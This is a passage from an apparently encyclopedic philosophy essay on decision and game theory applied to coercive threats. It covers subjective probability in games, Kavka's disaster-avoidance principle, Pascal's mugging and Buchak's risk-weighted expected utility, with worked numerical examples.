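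### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should treat a game much as she would any other decision, by forming her own probabilities for the other players' moves and maximising her expected utility. As Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they thought that the other players' rationality, like their goals and beliefs, is an empirical question. A player should use all her evidence about how the others behave, but no standard of rationality determines which probabilities she should reach. Rational players may therefore choose strategies that do not form a Nash equilibrium.

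In the threat game, this permits very different choices. Let p be the chance that the target complies with a binding threat, and b the chance that it complies with a bluff. A binding threat is then worth 15p − 5, a bluff 10b, and silence 0.

| What the threatener believes about the target | p | b | Binding threat | Bluff | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can recognise a binding threat and fears it | 0.9 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
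| It can't tell a binding threat from a bluff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 9 | 0 |
| It is stubborn and ignores bluffs | 0.2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A threatener with the first belief binds itself, and will carry out the threat if the target refuses. With the second belief, it bluffs. With the third, it does as well by staying silent as by bluffing, and better if a failed bluff would be even slightly embarrassing. None of these beliefs gives a threatener that has not bound itself a reason to punish a refusal.

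In a comment under the same title, Harsanyi (1982) objected that this approach leaves out important information: the players are rational and expect each other to be. Suppose the target maximises expected utility, knows the payoffs and can see whether the threatener is bound. It will comply with every binding threat and refuse every bluff, so a threatener that knows all this must set p at 1 and b at 0. He also thought that game theory could help players form reasonable expectations about people who are not completely rational.

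The two sides may not be far apart in a case like this, since Kadane and Larkey can agree that a player with good evidence of her opponent's rationality should use it. The disagreement matters more when rationality leaves several possibilities open. If the threatener and the target both commit in secret, a rational target might comply or refuse, so the threatener can't work out p from the target's rationality alone and needs evidence about this target or others like it. Kadane and Larkey observed that the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more on their approach than in conventional game theory. In the threat game, earlier encounters would supply that evidence.

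### Measuring beliefs about an opponent

A more technical difficulty is what these probabilities mean. Roughly, someone's subjective probability for an event is 0.9 if she values a dollar paid only if the event happens as much as an objective 90% chance of a dollar. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out that offering a player such a bet on her opponent's choice may change what the opponent does.

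Offering the threatener a bet to measure the probability of compliance can change that probability. If the bet pays another 10 when the target complies, compliance is worth 20 instead of 10, and a binding threat is worth making if the chance of compliance is above 0.2 rather than above 1/3. A target that hears about the bet then has more reason to expect a binding threat, and so more reason to comply.

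Aumann and Dreze's solution uses only strategies that the player already has. In the threat game, the threatener could compare making a binding threat with a lottery that gives it 10 with a probability of 0.9 and −5 otherwise. If it is indifferent between them, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to compliance. They prove that a player with consistent preferences among such options acts as if she assigned probabilities to her opponent's choices and maximised expected utility. But they admit that they have no wholly satisfactory way to observe these preferences, because forcing a player to choose between two strategies also changes the game.

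Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) say in *Elicitation for games* that an analyst needs no special method to obtain probabilities for an opponent's moves. She can treat them like any other uncertain event, as long as she allows for a possible connection between the player's act and the event. The threat game does this by giving binding threats and bluffs separate probabilities of success. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* reconciles Harsanyi's approach with subjective probability by supposing that players learn each other's probabilities and utilities through gambles. This supposition makes sense for traders, but a kidnapper and the family he is threatening are unlikely to bet with each other.

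Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, argues that some choices can't be assessed one at a time. In his example, an all-knowing being tosses a coin. On heads he appears as an angel and rewards a decision to live honestly, and on tails he appears as a demon and rewards dishonesty. But he gives the reward only if you would have made the same decision had the coin landed the other way. When the angel appears, the value of choosing honesty depends on what you would have chosen if the demon had appeared. Each complete strategy still has an expected utility. Always choosing honesty, for example, gives you a 50% chance of a fortune. The example challenges the practice of valuing each act separately more than it challenges expected utility itself.

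Analysts who advise people facing real opponents usually settle for a rough model. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) recommend putting probabilities on the opponent's utilities, beliefs and way of reasoning, then solving the problem from his point of view to forecast what he will do. The analyst then maximises expected utility given that forecast. They compare this to an employee working out what her boss values before she asks for a raise.

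One of their models limits the regress by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. In the threat game, a target that thinks one step ahead might assume that threateners, without much thought, punish half of all refusals, and it therefore complies. A target that thinks two steps ahead expects the threatener to choose its best act after a refusal, which is to back down, so it refuses. If the threatener thinks that 60% of targets think one step ahead and 40% think two, a bluff has an expected utility of 6. According to Banks and colleagues, people rarely think more than two steps ahead except in highly structured games such as chess.

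This is probably the best reply to Sugden. His regress is a serious problem for a theory of perfectly rational players who know nothing else about each other, but a threatener usually knows something about its target's habits. The forecast can still be badly wrong, as Brown and Cox's examples show, and a threatener that doesn't realise this may bind itself too readily.

### Guessing the chance of nuclear war

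Evidence about habits doesn't help much in estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. No two nuclear-armed superpowers have fought an all-out war, so nobody can count how often their threats fail to prevent one. Thoma notes that some writers distinguish cases where an agent can at least judge the probabilities subjectively from cases of ignorance, where she can't assign any.

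In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff attacked the idea that maximising expected utility is the test of rationality in military strategy and foreign policy. The result of such a calculation can depend on a guessed probability. Suppose a government thinks that giving up its nuclear weapons would create a 20% chance of domination by its rival, and that keeping them creates a 2% chance of nuclear war. Keeping them has the higher expected utility if war would be less than ten times as bad as domination. If the chance of war is 0.2%, that threshold rises to a hundred times as bad, and if it is 10%, the threshold falls to twice as bad. Advisers with different guesses can each produce a calculation that supports the policy they already prefer.

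In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) argues more broadly that Cold War theorists reduced rationality to following rules of calculation, which people or machines can do without understanding the problem they are solving. Better estimates of the probabilities and utilities would not answer this criticism, since a strategist could have accurate numbers and still not understand what he was preparing to do.

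#### Kavka's principle of disaster avoidance

In a 1980 article, Kavka considered the choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination. He took a utilitarian point of view, which counts the harm to everyone, and thought that neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle the choice. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, would require the government to disarm however unlikely war was, because war is worse than domination.

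Kavka proposed a principle of disaster avoidance for choices in which the agent can rank the possible disasters by severity and likelihood but can't put reliable numbers on either. The agent should choose the option that is least likely to lead to any disaster. In the example, a 2% chance of war is smaller than a 20% chance of domination, so the government should keep its weapons. Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

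The principle needs much less information than expected utility does, but it ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. If the chance of war were 19% and the chance of domination 20%, the principle would still favour keeping the weapons, even if war might kill everyone. It is most convincing when one disaster is much less likely than the other and not vastly worse. To check this, the government has to make rough versions of the estimates it was trying to avoid.

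Under the principle, a target that would only lose some money by complying should comply at the slightest risk of a disastrous punishment. But if complying would itself be a certain disaster, the target should refuse as long as punishment is less than certain. A threatener that demands too much can therefore lead a target that follows the principle to refuse.

#### Using a range of probabilities

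Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation instead. The agent considers every probability that is consistent with what it knows and picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility. Suppose the threatener knows only that the chance of compliance is between 0.2 and 0.9. A binding threat is then worth between −2 and 8.5, so the threatener stays silent and gets 0. Suppose the target thinks the chance of punishment is between 0.05 and 0.4. Refusing is then worth between −2.5 and −20, so it complies and loses 10. The method therefore makes threateners less likely to issue threats, but it also makes targets more likely to give in to them.

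Defenders of expected utility can reply that rough probabilities are often good enough. If the target's estimates run from 0.3 to 0.8, they are all above the threshold of 0.2, so it should comply whichever is right. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the calculation at least shows that the target most needs to find out whether the probability is above 0.2. Thoma adds that expected utility could be the right standard for judging choices even if it is a bad method for making them, since most people might do better with simpler rules. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does little to help a government whose estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

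### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The worse the punishment, the lower the target's critical risk. If there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be, the critical risk can be arbitrarily close to zero. A stranger with no visible power can exploit this by claiming to be able to do something unimaginably terrible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem, known as Pascal's mugging, in a 2009 dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets a few dollars.

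Suppose the target in the threat game thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a mugger can and will do what he threatens. If the harm he threatens is 50, refusing loses the target 0.00000005 on average. If it is a trillion, refusing loses 1,000 on average, and the target should hand over its 10. However small the chance is, the mugger can name a harm large enough to make handing over the 10 the better choice, provided that the chance doesn't fall as the harm grows.

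#### Limiting the utilities

If nothing can be worse for the target than −1,000,000, its critical risk can't fall below 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000, so it can ignore the one-in-a-billion mugger however much harm he threatens. The axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage used to justify expected utility in the 1950s support this solution, because they permit only bounded utilities. But further harm hardly lowers utility close to the limit, so a target that cares about other people might have to regard the deaths of ten billion as scarcely worse than the deaths of one billion.

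#### Doubting larger claims more

The target may also think that the more harm the mugger threatens, the less likely he is to be telling the truth. If the chance of a harm of size H is 1/H, the expected loss is always 1, and the target should keep its 10. But the chance has to fall fast enough. If it is 1/√H, the expected loss is √H, which exceeds 10 once H is above 100.

There are good reasons to doubt larger claims more. A liar can easily add zeros to the harm he threatens, and if he knows how the target reasons, he will add as many as he needs. The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to have that power should doubt that they do. It is harder to show that the probability must always fall as fast as the harm grows. A few symbols can express an unimaginably large number, so a rule that merely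 favours simple hypotheses won't lower the probability enough.

#### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another option is to treat any chance below, say, one in a million as zero. The target can then dismiss the mugger without deciding how bad the harm would be. But small risks add up. A target that receives 2,000 separate threats, each with a one-in-two-million chance of being genuine, would ignore all of them and accept a total risk of about one in a thousand. To avoid this, it has to decide which threats to group together, and the rule doesn't specify how. Any cut-off also seems arbitrary.

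#### Counting the muggers that payment attracts

A target known to pay will attract more muggers. If paying 10 once leads to another 100 demands for 10 each, a target that pays them all loses 1,010 in total. Counting these later losses doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a mugger can threaten a harm large enough to outweigh any sum of money.

The argument is stronger if it counts the harm as well as the money. Suppose a known payer receives 100 demands and a known refuser receives one, and each demand is equally likely to come from someone with terrible powers, who might hurt the target even after being paid. If such a person is 50 times less likely to hurt a payer than a refuser, the payer still runs twice the refuser's total risk, because the payer faces 100 times as many demands. Increasing the harm doesn't change the comparison, since it makes both risks worse in the same proportion.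 But the argument works only if refusing reduces the number of demands, and muggers may not know in advance who will refuse.

The replies about doubt and incentives seem the most promising for threats, because the mugger chooses what to claim. They do not make a nuclear threat less serious. The threatened harm is also enormous, but everyone can see that the weapons exist without relying on the threatener's word.

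### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

Even with exact probabilities, a careful person may not want to maximise expected utility. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This pattern is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. No utilities for the three sums can make both choices maximise expected utility, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each.

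The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which such choices can be rational. For a gamble with two outcomes, the agent starts from the worse one and adds a share of the possible improvement:

risk-weighted utility = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the agent gives to that chance. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and values a gamble at the average utility of the worse result from two independent tries. A similar calculation for three outcomes allows both common choices in the Allais paradox if, for example, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

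In the threat game, a target that refuses gets 0 with probability 1 − q and −50 with probability q. With r(p) = p², refusing is worth

−50 + 50(1 − q)²

Complying is worth −10, so it is better when (1 − q)² is below 0.8, which means q is above about 0.106. A maximin target compares only the worst outcomes, −50 and −10, so it complies if there is any chance of punishment. The table also shows when a threatener following each rule would make a binding threat.

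| Rule | Target complies if the chance of punishment is above | Threatener makes a binding threat if the chance of compliance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | 0.106 | 0.577 |
| Maximin | 0 | Only if compliance is certain |

Caution therefore makes an agent easier to threaten and less willing to bind itself to threats of its own. A threatener can also use a smaller threat against a cautious target. Against the risk-weighted target, a chance of punishment just over 10.6% is enough, so the threatener's average loss if the target refuses anyway falls from 1 to 0.53. Against a maximin target, a 1% chance is enough, and the average loss is 0.05. Under all three rules, an unbound threatener should back down after a refusal, because that choice involves no risk.

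A threatener can exploit a maximin target only if the target is certain that complying will keep it safe. If the target thinks the threatener might take the 10 and punish it anyway, the worst outcome of complying is −60. The worst outcome of refusing is −50, so the target refuses.

#### Whether expected utility can allow for caution

Defenders of expected utility can often describe the same caution by changing the utilities. A target that would lose 94.7 from punishment, where the usual target would lose 50, also complies at a risk of 10.6%. The two descriptions give different predictions only when the choice changes. If the demand rose from 10 to 40, the target with the larger loss would comply at a risk above 42%, but the risk-weighted target would comply only above 55%. A threatener that has seen a target give in once can't tell which description fits that target.

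Changing the utilities of the sums of money doesn't resolve the Allais paradox, so defenders of expected utility maximisation usually argue that people who make both choices are irrational. A common argument is that these people violate separability and can make a series of choices that leaves them certain to lose out. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that instrumental rationality requires separability only of agents who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. If she is right, a cautious target without that desire makes no mistake by giving in at a risk of 11%.

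Caution can make a target's choice depend on whether it considers repeated threats separately or together. Suppose the risk-weighted target faces 100 independent threats, each with a 15% chance of punishment if it refuses. If it considers them one at a time, that chance is always above its threshold of 10.6%, so it complies with every threat and loses 1,000 in total. But the punishments are likely to average out over all 100 threats, and refusing them all has a risk-weighted utility of about −850, so a target that considers them together would prefer to refuse. A threatener that understands this should make its demands one at a time and not reveal that more will follow.
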